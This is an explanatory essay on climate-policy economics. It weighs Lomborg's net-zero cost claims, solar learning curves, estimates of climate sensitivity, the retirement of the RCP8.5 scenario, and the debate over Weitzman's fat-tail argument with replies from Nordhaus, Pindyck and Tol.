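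*‘Net Zero’ Fails the Cost-Benefit Test* (Lomborg 2023), written before that year's summit in Dubai, drew on two papers in *Climate Change Economics*, one by Tol. The Patriot Post's *In Brief* quotes Lomborg's conclusion that each dollar spent would avoid less than 17 cents of climate damage, and that the loss over the century would be more than $1,800 trillion.

Lomborg gave the 2023 loss without discounting, whereas his 2026 figures appear to be discounted, so the gap between them does not show that net zero has become much cheaper or that its return has halved. Without discounting, the 2026 cost would rise to about $1,300 trillion and the return to between 12 and 15 cents, fairly close to the 2023 result. This agreement would be more reassuring if the two calculations were independent, but Lomborg relied on Tol's work for both.

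### Studies that favour tighter limits

The UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways annex 3* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared keeping warming below 1.5°C with letting it go higher, and found that overshooting would probably cost the world much more overall, because the extra damage, the spending on adaptation and the lost side benefits of cutting emissions would exceed the savings. Overshooting was cheaper only in scenarios that combined very low damage, no side benefits and a high discount rate, which the researchers considered "highly unlikely". Lomborg's assumptions are close to these, which explains much of the difference between the two results.

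Barrage and Nordhaus, whose damage estimates are far from alarming, also find that a 2°C limit is better than continuing with current policies. That doesn't show that global net zero by 2050 is worth its cost, because staying within 2°C may not require reaching zero that soon. BloombergNEF thinks it does, but the UN Environment Programme projects 2.1°C of warming if countries and companies keep their existing net-zero promises, even though some of the largest countries have promised it only for 2060 or 2070. The evidence is better for a limit of around 2°C than for 1.5°C, particularly in calculations that end in 2100, which leave less time for the benefits of the stricter limit to exceed its costs.

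Nilsson contrasts the calculator's results with a finding by Britain's energy system operator, which plans the country's power and gas networks, that its net-zero scenario was the "cheapest option". Lomborg's site shows enormous costs and small benefits for Britain. The two results are not quite comparable, because the operator compared different ways of running Britain's energy system, while Lomborg estimates a loss to the whole economy. The ranking of energy scenarios can also depend on whether the total includes a charge for the emissions of scenarios that cut them more slowly. Still, the British result is evidence against the idea that net zero must be ruinous whatever a country's starting point.

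### Should governments have paid for research instead?

Lomborg proposes research into cheaper clean energy as an alternative to net-zero targets. In *The net zero revolt has begun* (Dhaka Tribune, 2026), he urged governments to stop making energy more expensive and turn to "innovation which will eventually make green energy cheaper". He wants them to fund research instead of subsidizing solar panels and wind turbines that can't yet compete.

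When the Copenhagen panel favoured energy research in 2009, solar power was far more expensive than coal or gas. Gongloff cites figures from the investment bank Lazard for the cost of electricity over a plant's lifetime. Solar then cost $359 per megawatt-hour, coal $111 and the most efficient gas plants $83. The cost of solar has since fallen by 81 per cent, to about $68, and that of onshore wind by 47 per cent. Coal and gas cost about the same as before, or slightly more.

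In *The Fossil-Fuel Endgame Doesn't Require a COP Consensus*, Wagner reports even steeper falls over the past ten years: about 90 per cent for solar, 70 per cent for onshore wind and more than 90 per cent for batteries. His source for solar tracks the price of panels, which are only part of the cost of a solar farm. This may explain some of the difference from Lazard.

Clean energy did become much cheaper, then, and it did so while governments were paying people to install it. The price of solar panels has fallen by around 20 per cent every time the world's capacity has doubled. Economists call this pattern a learning curve:

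price after n doublings = starting price × 0.8^n

After world capacity doubles once, a panel that cost $100 costs $80. After seven doublings, when capacity is 128 times as large, it costs $21. The usual explanation is that larger factories make panels more cheaply, suppliers and workers find ways to save time and material, and manufacturers with growing sales can afford their own research.

Jendrischik concludes that funding research without deployment would stop the cost reductions that come from building more of a technology. He notes that 2,905 model forecasts of solar prices were all wrong in the same direction, and that carbon capture, which never reached a mass market, has not become cheap.

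The learning curve alone can't prove this. Scientists were improving solar cells during the same years, and lower prices caused some of the growth in capacity by attracting more buyers. Carbon capture also differs from solar power because engineers design much of the equipment for a particular site, while factories mass-produce solar panels. A large market doesn't guarantee a steep fall in cost either, as the more modest drop for wind power shows.

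But research grants probably could not have made solar panels cheap without customers. Much of what makes panels cheap happens in large factories, which companies build only when they expect many buyers. Lomborg's advice would have left out this important part of the process, at least for solar power and batteries. Ignoring it also makes early subsidies look worse than they were. Dividing the cost of the first solar subsidies by the tonnes of carbon dioxide those panels avoided gives a very high price per tonne, but that calculation omits the lower price that every later buyer paid.

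The advice is better for technologies that don't yet work well enough to sell. Subsidizing thousands of fusion power stations would make no sense today, but funding research on fusion might. The hard part for a government is deciding when a technology is ready for a larger market, and in 2009 little about the price of solar suggested that it was ready.

If Lomborg's three models are as pessimistic about clean technology as earlier ones were about solar power, they overestimate the cost of net zero. The savings from cheaper technology would be largest in electricity, though, and a model that forecasts the cost of solar power accurately can still underestimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels in steelmaking or aviation.

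Cheap solar power also tests Lomborg's prediction, made in his argument with Yohe, that everyone would switch once renewable energy cost less than fossil fuels. Gongloff says solar and wind have been cheaper than all the fossil alternatives for a decade. People are switching, but coal remains the largest single source of electricity worldwide, as Loghmani, Fu and Wagner point out in *A global dataset for coal-to-renewables cost crossover analysis*. In BloombergNEF's base case, which assumes that governments adopt no further climate policies, carbon dioxide emissions fall by only 21 per cent by 2050, and the world warms by 2.4°C. Another model, En-ROADS, gives 2.8°C for the same fall.

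Lomborg could reply that clean energy isn't cheaper yet, because a solar farm produces nothing at night and Lazard's lifetime costs don't include everything needed to fill the gap. That is a reasonable objection, though cheaper batteries are weakening it. Even so, the slow decline in emissions supports Yohe's view that new technology needs a carbon price or some other policy to displace existing equipment.

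In the Ghana column, Lomborg takes the slow progress as a sign that net zero is hopeless. Fossil fuels still supply more than four-fifths of the world's energy, and at the pace of the past half-century, he writes, they will not be gone until 2997. This is a poor forecast because for most of those fifty years solar power was far too expensive to compete. Jendrischik has also criticized a chart of Lomborg's for using primary energy, which counts the heat that engines and power stations waste as though it were useful. An electric car needs much less energy than a petrol car to travel the same distance, so the world doesn't have to replace all the fossil energy it now burns.

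Wagner notes that even in the gloomiest scenario from the oil company Shell, the world gets close to zero emissions by 2100. He expects average warming of 2.2 to 2.8°C on that timetable, and trillions of dollars less damage if the world gets there decades sooner.

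## Has the world warmed as slowly as the lukewarmers expected?

Every estimate of what a climate policy is worth depends on how much the world would warm without it. Temperatures over the past decade make it less likely that warming will be as mild as lukewarmers expected, though they don't rule it out. The critics' complaint that climate researchers were assuming far too much carbon dioxide has held up much better.

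### Estimating sensitivity from the warming so far

Climate models estimate sensitivity by simulating clouds, oceans and ice. Lewis doesn't trust these estimates. He cites a respected model whose sensitivity changed by a factor of two when its developers altered how it represents rainfall, with no obvious change in how well it otherwise performed.

Lewis starts from the Earth's energy budget instead. Greenhouse gases reduce the heat that escapes to space, and scientists call this change in the energy balance forcing. The planet warms in response, and a warmer planet radiates more heat. Until the extra radiation matches the forcing, the difference goes mostly into the oceans. Subtracting the heat still entering the oceans from the forcing therefore gives the extra heat that the planet now radiates, and comparing that with the warming so far gives the sensitivity:

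S = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ (ΔF − ΔN)

The best-known use of this formula is by Otto and colleagues (2013), in *Energy budget constraints on climate response*. They compared 2000–2009 with 1860–1879, using these inputs:

- F₂ₓ, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, was 3.44 watts per square metre. The more usual figure of 3.7 would raise the result by only about 0.1°C.
- ΔT, the observed warming, was 0.75°C.
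- ΔF, the change in forcing, was 1.95 watts.
- ΔN, the change in the heat entering the oceans, was 0.65 watts.

The sensitivity is then 3.44 × 0.75 ÷ (1.95 − 0.65), or about 2.0°C.

The least certain of these inputs is the change in forcing, because of aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning coal and oil. They reflect sunlight and make clouds brighter, so they hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. Estimates of this cooling run from 0.6 to 1.6 watts per square metre, according to Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*. If aerosols cool the planet more than Otto's team assumed, total forcing has risen less, and the same warming implies a more sensitive climate:

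| Aerosol cooling, compared with Otto's assumption | Change in forcing | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 watts weaker | 2.25 | 1.6°C |
| As assumed | 1.95 | 2.0°C |
| 0.3 watts stronger | 1.65 | 2.6°C |
| 0.5 watts stronger | 1.45 | 3.2°C |

An error of half a watt, well within the range of published estimates, is enough to turn a lukewarm result into a conventional one. An error of 0.3 watts raises the sensitivity estimate by 0.6°C in one direction but lowers it by only 0.4°C in the other. The historical record is therefore stronger evidence against very low sensitivity than against very high sensitivity.

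Otto's team gave a range of 1.2 to 3.9°C. Lewis was one of the 17 authors, several of whom had also written IPCC reports, and he later produced lower estimates with Curry. In *The implications for climate sensitivity of AR5 forcing and heat uptake estimates*, Lewis and Curry (2015) used periods with similar volcanic activity and the IPCC's own forcing data. Their best estimate was about 1.6°C. Their update, *Impact of recent forcing and ocean heat uptake data on estimates of climate sensitivity* (2018), gave 1.5°C, or nearly 1.7°C with temperature data that fill in the gaps in the Arctic.

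A Norwegian group, Ragnhild Skeie and colleagues, also got a low result, with a median of 1.9°C, using a different statistical method from Lewis's. But as Lewis (2018) pointed out, climate models average 3.0°C when researchers apply the same kind of calculation to their simulations of the past, so there was a real discrepancy to explain.

### Does the record hide part of the warming?

The energy-budget formula works only if each degree of warming always sends the same amount of extra heat to space. Armour (2017) argued that the amount depends on where the warming happens. The Southern Ocean has warmed little, but models project that it will warm substantially over the coming centuries. As its sea ice melts, dark water will absorb sunlight that the ice now reflects. Changing patterns of sea-surface temperature also affect tropical clouds, so that the planet sheds less heat per degree over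 time. If Armour is right, estimates based on the warming to date understate how sensitive the climate will prove to be.

Otto's paper, which Lewis co-wrote, had already described its formula as giving a lower bound for the eventual warming, because slow warming of the oceans at high latitudes can mask feedbacks there.

In his 2018 reply to a later version of the argument, Lewis focused on the gap between the warming pattern in models and the one that ships and satellites recorded. Some researchers attributed the gap to natural variability. Lewis answered that variability can't explain much of it if the models simulate variability realistically. The models might instead have the wrong past forcing or the wrong response to it, or the ocean data might be inaccurate. This is a fair reply, since scientists use models to estimate the correction and Lewis disputes the models' reliability. But it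 gives no reason to assume the correction is zero. With a model-based correction, the energy budget since 1971 is hard to reconcile with a sensitivity below 2.4°C and sets almost no upper limit on sensitivity.

The early data are a problem too. Lewis and Curry measured warming from a baseline in the nineteenth century, when few ships and weather stations kept records. In a published comment on the 2018 paper, Cowtan and Jacobs (2020) list problems with observations and uncertain forcings among the possible causes of Lewis and Curry's low result.

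Scientists can avoid some of these weaknesses by also using other evidence. Steven Sherwood, a climate scientist at the University of New South Wales, led a team that combined the historical record with studies of individual feedbacks and evidence from past ice ages and warm periods. In a summary on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, the team put sensitivity slightly above 3°C, with a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1°C. They gave a less than 5 per cent chance that it was below 2°C and a 6 to 18 per cent chance that it was above 4.5°C.

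Their work strongly influenced the IPCC, whose 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Its previous report had put the bottom of the likely range at 1.5°C. Lewis had been right to doubt the climate models. The spread of their sensitivities had widened, and the 2021 report stopped relying on them. According to a post on Curry's blog, *Important new paper challenges IPCC’s claims about climate sensitivity* (2022), the models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, and the IPCC itself judged some of them too sensitive.

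In 2022 Lewis reworked the Sherwood team's calculation and estimated climate sensitivity at 2.16°C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.55 to 3.2°C. He criticized their statistics at length, but correcting those alone raised the estimate slightly. The large fall came from his different input values, such as the one for carbon dioxide forcing. Lewis concluded that sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely when the result depends so heavily on such assumptions. Sherwood and Chris Forest disputed his result in 2024. In *Comment on "Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?"* (2025), Lewis replied that he had corrected real errors and had never claimed that the historical evidence excludes a high value.

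Newer research hasn't settled how sensitive the climate is. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, still describe the range as large. Boardman and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 2.2°C, which allows for the pattern of warming, and a 2025 estimate of 4.5°C by the climatologist James Hansen and others. ScienceBlog's *New Study Reduces Absolute Worst-Case Warming Scenario* reports that research on the last ice age has made the most extreme values less likely but left most projections unchanged.

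Mosher's bet that sensitivity is below 3°C has roughly even odds on the IPCC's figures, so a lukewarmer by his definition holds a respectable view. But most of the evidence is against someone who is confident that it's below 2°C.

### Forecasts from the slow years

From 1998 to 2012 the world warmed by only about 0.05°C per decade, less than half the average rate since 1951. Many critics took this as a sign that scientists had exaggerated the problem. In a Times column in May 2013, Ridley used Otto's paper to argue that climate policy was misguided. *Matt Ridley's misguided climate change policy* (dana1981, 2013), a reply to Ridley, quotes Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of Otto's co-authors. Allen said the results meant that changes expected by 2050 "might take until 2065 to materialise instead". When the Cambridge economist Chris Hope put the new estimates into his model, the social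 cost of carbon fell only from about $100 a tonne to $80.

The slow decade had little effect on Otto's estimate of sensitivity. Data for 2000–2009 gave 2.0°C and data for 1970–2009 gave 1.9°C, because the calculation includes the heat still flowing into the oceans. The estimate of the transient climate response did fall, from 1.6°C with data for the 1990s to 1.3°C with data for the 2000s. The transient response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 per cent a year, which takes about 70 years, too short a time for the deep ocean to catch up. The slowdown was therefore some reason to expect less warming by mid-century, but hardly any reason to expect less in the long run.

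Even the lower estimate of the transient response now looks too low. Boardman and colleagues compared 31 climate models and found that those with more past warming also had a higher transient response. They used this relationship and the observed warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024 to estimate a transient response of 1.81°C, with a 90 per cent range of 1.28 to 2.33°C. Some of the difference from Otto's 1.3°C comes from this change of method. Adding the record years up to 2024 raised Boardman's estimate only slightly.

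Otto's range of 0.9 to 2.0°C included 1.8°C, as the food research group TABLE noted at the time, so the 2013 paper was not wrong. The mistake was to treat its central estimate as a forecast. Its authors had advised caution about any short period.

Few lukewarmers made checkable forecasts, but Ridley did. In 2015, his best guess was about one degree of warming this century, or 0.1°C per decade. The average temperature was about 0.9°C above that of the late nineteenth century in 2001–2010 and about 1.2°C above it in 2015–2024. The world thus warmed by about 0.3°C, roughly a third of Ridley's total for the century, in some fourteen years. That is more than 0.2°C per decade, over twice his rate. Ridley could still be right by 2100, but only if warming slowed to roughly a third of its recent pace, and the temperature record shows no sign of a slowdown.

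Single years are poor evidence for either side. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, pushed up temperatures in 1998, which made the trend over the following years look flat. Another helped make 2024 the first year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, and 2025 was slightly cooler. Averaging over a decade or more reduces the effect of these swings.

A better lukewarmer reply is that cleaner air caused some of the recent acceleration. Sulphur pollution offsets some of the warming from greenhouse gases, and it has fallen since about 1980, so warming can speed up without the climate being more sensitive. But if removing the pollution had a large effect, aerosols had probably been cooling the planet strongly, and strong aerosol cooling implies high sensitivity in the energy-budget formula.

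Michaels was also partly right that models predict too much warming. When Boardman's team used observations up to 2024 to narrow the projections, the results fell in the low to middle part of the latest models' range. The hottest models overestimate warming, but the record doesn't support a forecast as low as Ridley's.

### When the worst case became the expected one

To project temperatures, researchers need an emissions scenario as well as a figure for sensitivity. For about a decade, many of them used a scenario called RCP8.5, named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Energy modellers published it in 2011 as one of four scenarios for climate models.

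In the RCP8.5 scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold, with people turning coal into fuel for their cars once oil runs short. The world warms by nearly 5°C. This seemed more plausible in 2011 than it does now, because emissions had risen by 30 per cent in a decade and clean energy was expensive. Even so, its designers chose it to represent the high end, around the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy, according to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

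Many scientists and journalists then described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. Hausfather and his co-authors partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The mistake affected estimates of damage. For example, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's projection of a 23 per cent loss of output was based on about as much warming as RCP8.5 would bring. Critics of climate policy used the scenario too, including Lomborg, who measured the Paris pledges against it.

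It's hard to say how many studies misused RCP8.5. Liebreich, in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, found 105,000 papers on Google Scholar that mention the scenario and thought that perhaps most used it inappropriately. But the count includes papers that criticize the scenario or use it legitimately to study extreme warming.

Objections came from several directions:

- In 1995, long before RCP8.5 existed, Jesse Ausubel argued that the world's energy had been getting steadily less carbon-intensive for decades without any climate policy. Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, traces the whole criticism back to this paper.
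- In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5 to happen.
- In 2019 Ritchie and Hausfather wrote that about 3°C of warming, rather than 4 or 5°C, was now business as usual.
- In January 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters published an article in *Nature* urging people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome.

Some climate scientists were slow to see why the phrase "business as usual" mattered. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop it but thought that doing so would be "just not very substantive". He underestimated the problem, because calling a 90th-percentile scenario the expected one makes every benefit of cutting emissions look larger than it is. Readers can't correct for this unless they know which scenario an estimate uses.

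Pielke deserves credit for doing more than almost anyone to publicize the misuse. But critics of alarmism weren't the only ones who objected to it. Hausfather and Peters are mainstream researchers who want faster emission cuts, and theirs is the article that the designers of the new scenarios cite.

### The new scenarios

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues dropped RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, from the scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC report. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they write that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Their new High scenario has emissions "as high as plausible" if governments roll back existing policies. Their Medium scenario assumes policies stay as they were in 2025.

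Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 | Warming in 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 7,600 billion tonnes | 4.7°C |
| SSP3-7.0 (old) | 5,140 billion tonnes | 3.7°C |
| High (new) | 3,820 billion tonnes | 3.3°C |
| Medium (new) | 2,814 billion tonnes | 2.9°C |
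| Low (new) | 673 billion tonnes | 1.8°C |

President Trump welcomed the change on 17 May 2026, claiming that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. Carbon Brief's *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario* (2026) explains that the IPCC had made no such admission. A separate group of researchers designs the scenarios, and RCP8.5 was never a forecast.

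Pielke also overstates what the researchers decided. In *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* (Pielke 2026), he writes that the old high scenarios "describe impossible futures". But van Vuuren and colleagues count a scenario as plausible if its likelihood is more than negligible. They call this a subjective judgement and accept that the future might fall outside their range.

People disagree about how much credit climate policy deserves for the lower numbers. King, one of the researchers behind the new set of scenarios, credits climate action in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026). Liebreich calls the suggestion that RCP8.5 is "no longer" plausible a fig leaf for people who should have abandoned it ten years ago.

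Hausfather, Peters and Forster offer a rough way to estimate how much of the fall in projected warming reflects real progress. Warming under RCP8.5 was about 1.7°C higher than under the Medium scenario. But in the late 2010s the average scenario without climate policy led to about 3.5°C, the same figure the International Energy Agency gave before the Paris agreement. They expected 2.8°C under current policies, and they count the 0.7°C difference as real progress. On this estimate, the remaining 1.0°C of the 1.7°C gap, well over half, was never likely to happen.

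The 0.7°C estimate of real progress could be too low, because some of the scenarios in their average already allowed for cheaper clean energy. Climate Action Tracker, a group that monitors governments' policies, has lowered its own projection by 1.0°C since 2015. That figure would make real progress more than half of the 1.7°C and leave about 0.7°C that was never likely. Liebreich and King are therefore both partly right, but the estimates are too rough to show whose account explains more.

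The progress comes entirely from lower expectations about future emissions, since global emissions have yet to decline. Those expectations fell because solar, wind and batteries became cheap, coal use plateaued and governments adopted new policies. It is nearly impossible to separate the effects of technology and policy, since subsidies helped make solar power cheap.

The argument has since moved to warming after 2100. Hausfather calculates that the High scenario has about a 60 per cent chance of passing 4°C by 2150. Pielke objects in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that this revives RCP8.5, because the High scenario's total emissions by 2150 match those of RCP8.5 by 2100. The energy models stop at 2100, and the scenario's designers used simple rules to extend it so that researchers could study slow changes such as melting ice sheets. Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells called these numbers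 forecasts in the New York Times, and Pielke is right that nobody should call them that. But the world will keep warming for as long as people emit more carbon dioxide than they remove, including after 2100.

The new scenarios are also a problem for Lomborg. His recommended carbon tax would let the world warm by 3.75°C by 2100, more than the 3.3°C Hausfather expects if governments roll back their existing climate policies. Because warming would probably stay below Lomborg's optimum even after such a rollback, that optimum is no guide to how much more the world should do.

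Less carbon dioxide makes extreme warming less likely, but warming also depends on climate sensitivity, which is uncertain. Under the Medium scenario, Hausfather's 90 per cent range for warming by 2100 is 2.2 to 3.9°C. If Lewis is right about sensitivity, warming would be near the bottom of that range, which is still above 2°C. There is about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 4°C by 2100, and a 25 per cent chance by 2150 if emissions continue.

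## How did the critics answer the argument from catastrophe?

A 3 per cent chance of 4°C of warming by 2100 is small, but Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that small chances of extreme warming could matter more than everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate. Cline's value-at-risk tax had been an early attempt to price protection against a very sensitive climate. Weitzman claimed more generally that the expected loss might have no finite value. Even Manzi, in The New Republic's *Why the Decision to Tackle Climate Change Isn’t as Simple*, called this "the strongest existing argument" for a worldwide programme of emission cuts.

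### How an expected loss becomes infinite

The argument begins with η, the elasticity in Cline's discount rate, which also measures aversion to large losses. An extra dollar of consumption is worth 1/C^η to someone who consumes C. If η is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of its former level.

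Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. The answer is an average over all possible futures:

expected value = β × ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, f(y) is the probability of each outcome, and β allows for impatience. Disasters are large negative values of y. As y falls, e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, so the total is finite only if the probabilities shrink faster than e^(−ηy) grows.

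With a thin tail, the probabilities shrink fast enough to offset the exponential growth. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, where y has an average of zero and a spread of s, they shrink in proportion to e^(−y²/2s²), which eventually outweighs that growth because y is squared.

But the bell curve is the right one only if somebody knows s. In Weitzman's model, s is an abstract version of climate sensitivity, and scientists have to estimate it from a limited number of studies. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the bell curve into a different distribution, Student's t, which has a fat tail:

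f(y) ≈ 1 ÷ |y|^(n+k), for very bad outcomes

Here n is the number of observations and k represents prior knowledge. More research raises the exponent, but exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the expectation diverges.

The table shows an example with η = 2, s = 1 and n + k = 10. It leaves out constants, so only the direction within each column matters.

| y | Consumption left | Thin tail: value × probability | Fat tail: value × probability |
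| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.7% of today's | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.0000000000001 | 0.05 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | practically zero | 23,000 |

In this example, the fat-tail figures start to grow only after consumption has fallen below 0.7 per cent of today's level, which is too little for anyone to live on, so the infinite result comes from outcomes worse than everyone's death.

Weitzman knew this and added a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. An individual's value is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. He thought the figure for civilization should be much higher, and used 1,000 times as an example.

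Suppose today's consumption is 1 and gives welfare of 1,000, with death counted as zero, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The risk lowers expected welfare to 995. With η at 2, the welfare from consuming C is 1,001 − 1/C, so safe consumption of one-sixth also gives 995. People would therefore give up five-sixths of their consumption, or 83 per cent, to remove the risk. If today's welfare is instead set at 100, the figure for an individual life, they would give up a third. Someone with no aversion to risk, who counted only the lost consumption, would give up 0.5 per cent. The probability is the same in all three cases, and only the assumed badness of the catastrophe changes.

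A higher discount rate may not answer the argument from catastrophe either. Marginal Revolution's *Critique of Marty Weitzman on uncertainty* (2008) pointed out that in many models a higher discount rate goes with greater aversion to risk, "and thus we are back to worrying".

Weitzman still thought cost-benefit analysis could be informative, and he did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on cutting emissions. But he wanted economists to include the extreme outcomes and admit how much their results depended on guesses about them. Some of his admirers were less careful. Grist's *Take that, Bjørn* argued against Lomborg and Nordhaus that an analysis without plausible worst cases is "useless".

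### Nordhaus and Pindyck on the infinity

Nordhaus objected first to the assumption that zero consumption is infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's original formula implies that people should pay this however unlikely the impact is, even if the chance is one in 10 to the power of a million, but no society behaves that way or should.

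Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the same objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. Once there is a limit to how much an extra dollar can be worth, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. A thin tail can even justify paying more than a fat one, depending on the limit, the aversion to risk and the damage function. This can happen because a thin-tailed distribution may put more probability on outcomes that are severe but not extreme, where the limit on a dollar's value makes less difference.

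Nordhaus also disputed Weitzman's temperature estimates. Weitzman had taken the temperature that each of 22 climate sensitivity studies gave a 5 per cent chance of exceeding, and the average was 7°C. He then allowed for the extra greenhouse gas released when warming thaws soils, and rounded the results to a 5 per cent chance of passing 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of passing 20°C. Weitzman himself called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

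Nordhaus used a simple case to show that averaging the studies' upper limits was a mistake. Suppose one study estimates an average from 10 observations, with a wide margin of error, and another from 10,000, with a tiny one. Pooling the data gives a margin about as small as the second study's, while averaging the two margins gives one that is far too wide. Later evidence supports Nordhaus on this point, as the IPCC's 2021 range leaves roughly a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity is above 5°C, not 7°C.

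He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core records to argue for cutting off the distribution at about 12°C. In the past, carbon dioxide caused warming and warming also released carbon dioxide, so the correlation between the two overstates sensitivity and gives an upper limit. This removes the infinity, but 12°C of warming would also be a catastrophe. Weitzman had expected such replies, and said that a cut-off doesn't settle the question, because the answer then depends on how much damage the highest remaining temperatures would do.

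For his last test, Nordhaus collected figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and looked for large falls in output per person over ten years. These were surprisingly common, with declines of more than half making up 1.1 per cent of the records. Weitzman's result holds only if the tail is fat enough. If the chance of consumption falling below a fraction c of its old level is proportional to c^a, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite only when a is greater than η. Nordhaus estimated a at 4.2 for all the disasters and 2.4 for those that destroyed more than 70 per cent of output.

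With η at 2, the expected value is therefore finite, but only just for the worst disasters. Nordhaus claims a wider margin in his draft, apparently because he confuses the exponent for cumulative probability with the one for density. The records also cover single countries that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that hits every country at once.

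Nordhaus concluded that nobody had found a "loaded gun". He and Pindyck are right that the infinity comes from special assumptions. But Nordhaus also described a weaker kind of tail effect, in which the analyst can identify a best policy, but only after counting some very unlikely outcomes. For example, a planner might move houses further from a fault line after considering a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake, then find that still rarer ones make no difference. Climate change could easily be like this. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) estimated that around half or more of the expected loss in welfare comes from the tail. He added that most things people insure against, such as car crashes, also meet the IPCC's definition of "extremely unlikely", which is a chance of 5 per cent or less.

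Weitzman (2011) replied in a symposium with both economists that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the mathematics. That was a sensible retreat, but without the theorem, the size of the tail has to be estimated, and estimates can be modest. Pindyck (2012), in *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, fitted thin-tailed distributions to published figures and found that people would generally be willing to give up less than 2 per cent of consumption to limit warming, even though he allowed warming to reduce growth permanently. That finding supports moderate emission cuts but not a policy that costs 7 per cent of output.

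### Tol's models with fat tails

Tol's work makes the tail harder to dismiss, because he raised the problem before Weitzman did. In a 2003 paper, he found a small chance that climate change would reverse economic growth in some regions. People there would get poorer over time, so the discount rate for them would turn negative and future damage would count for more than present damage. The benefit of cutting emissions then became so large in some runs of the model that its variance had no limit. He wrote elsewhere that uncertainty "almost always calls for more stringent action", and he thought common sense favoured stopping climate change at a lower level than his own best estimates did.

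Tol looked for policies that remain sensible when the average is unreliable. In *Climate Policy under Fat-Tailed Risk*, he and Anthoff first calculated the carbon tax that maximizes expected welfare, and got $120 per tonne of carbon in 2010, or about $33 per tonne of carbon dioxide. They also found signs that this average was finite only because they had run the model a limited number of times. So they tried another rule, minimax regret. Regret is how much worse off people are under a given tax than if they had known the future and chosen the ideal one, and the rule picks the tax whose largest possible regret is smallest. Because that maximum might not exist, they used high percentiles of regret instead. This gave a tax of $100 to $170 per tonne of carbon, close to their first result.

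*Fat-tailed risk about climate change and climate policy* (Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, 2016) later explained why the best tax need not be infinite. Weitzman's model contains no policy, so the people in it cannot reduce their risk. If they can cut emissions enough to prevent the extreme outcomes, the expected loss may become finite, at least when there is some limit on warming, damage or aversion to risk. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore still be used with a fat-tailed risk under certain conditions. But this does not justify doing little, because the tax that Tol and Anthoff recommend is several times the current world average carbon price.

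### Manzi and the other disasters

In *Tom Friedman Has a Standing Invitation to My Weekly Poker Game*, Manzi (2009) accused Weitzman of "armchair climate science". The IPCC had published probabilities for warming, and its charts did not go beyond 8°C. Manzi was right to distrust Weitzman's 20°C figure, but he described it as a forecast for the next century, when Weitzman was writing about two centuries or more. The IPCC had also said in its report that sensitivities well above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded".

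Manzi argued that if Weitzman could not show that the IPCC's probabilities were too low, he was left with the point that nobody can prove a disaster impossible, which is true of every disaster. Any emissions carry some risk, so a government determined to avoid it would have to confiscate all cars and close every coal plant tomorrow, and Manzi saw no principled place to stop before that. He wrote that it is possible "to buy so much flood insurance that you can’t afford fire insurance", since there are also nuclear wars, engineered diseases and asteroids to worry about.

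This is a good objection to paying any price for safety, since a government that did so would soon run out of money. But a finite estimate of the loss does provide a stopping point, which is when cutting the next tonne of emissions would cost more than the expected harm it would prevent, including the harm from unlikely catastrophes.

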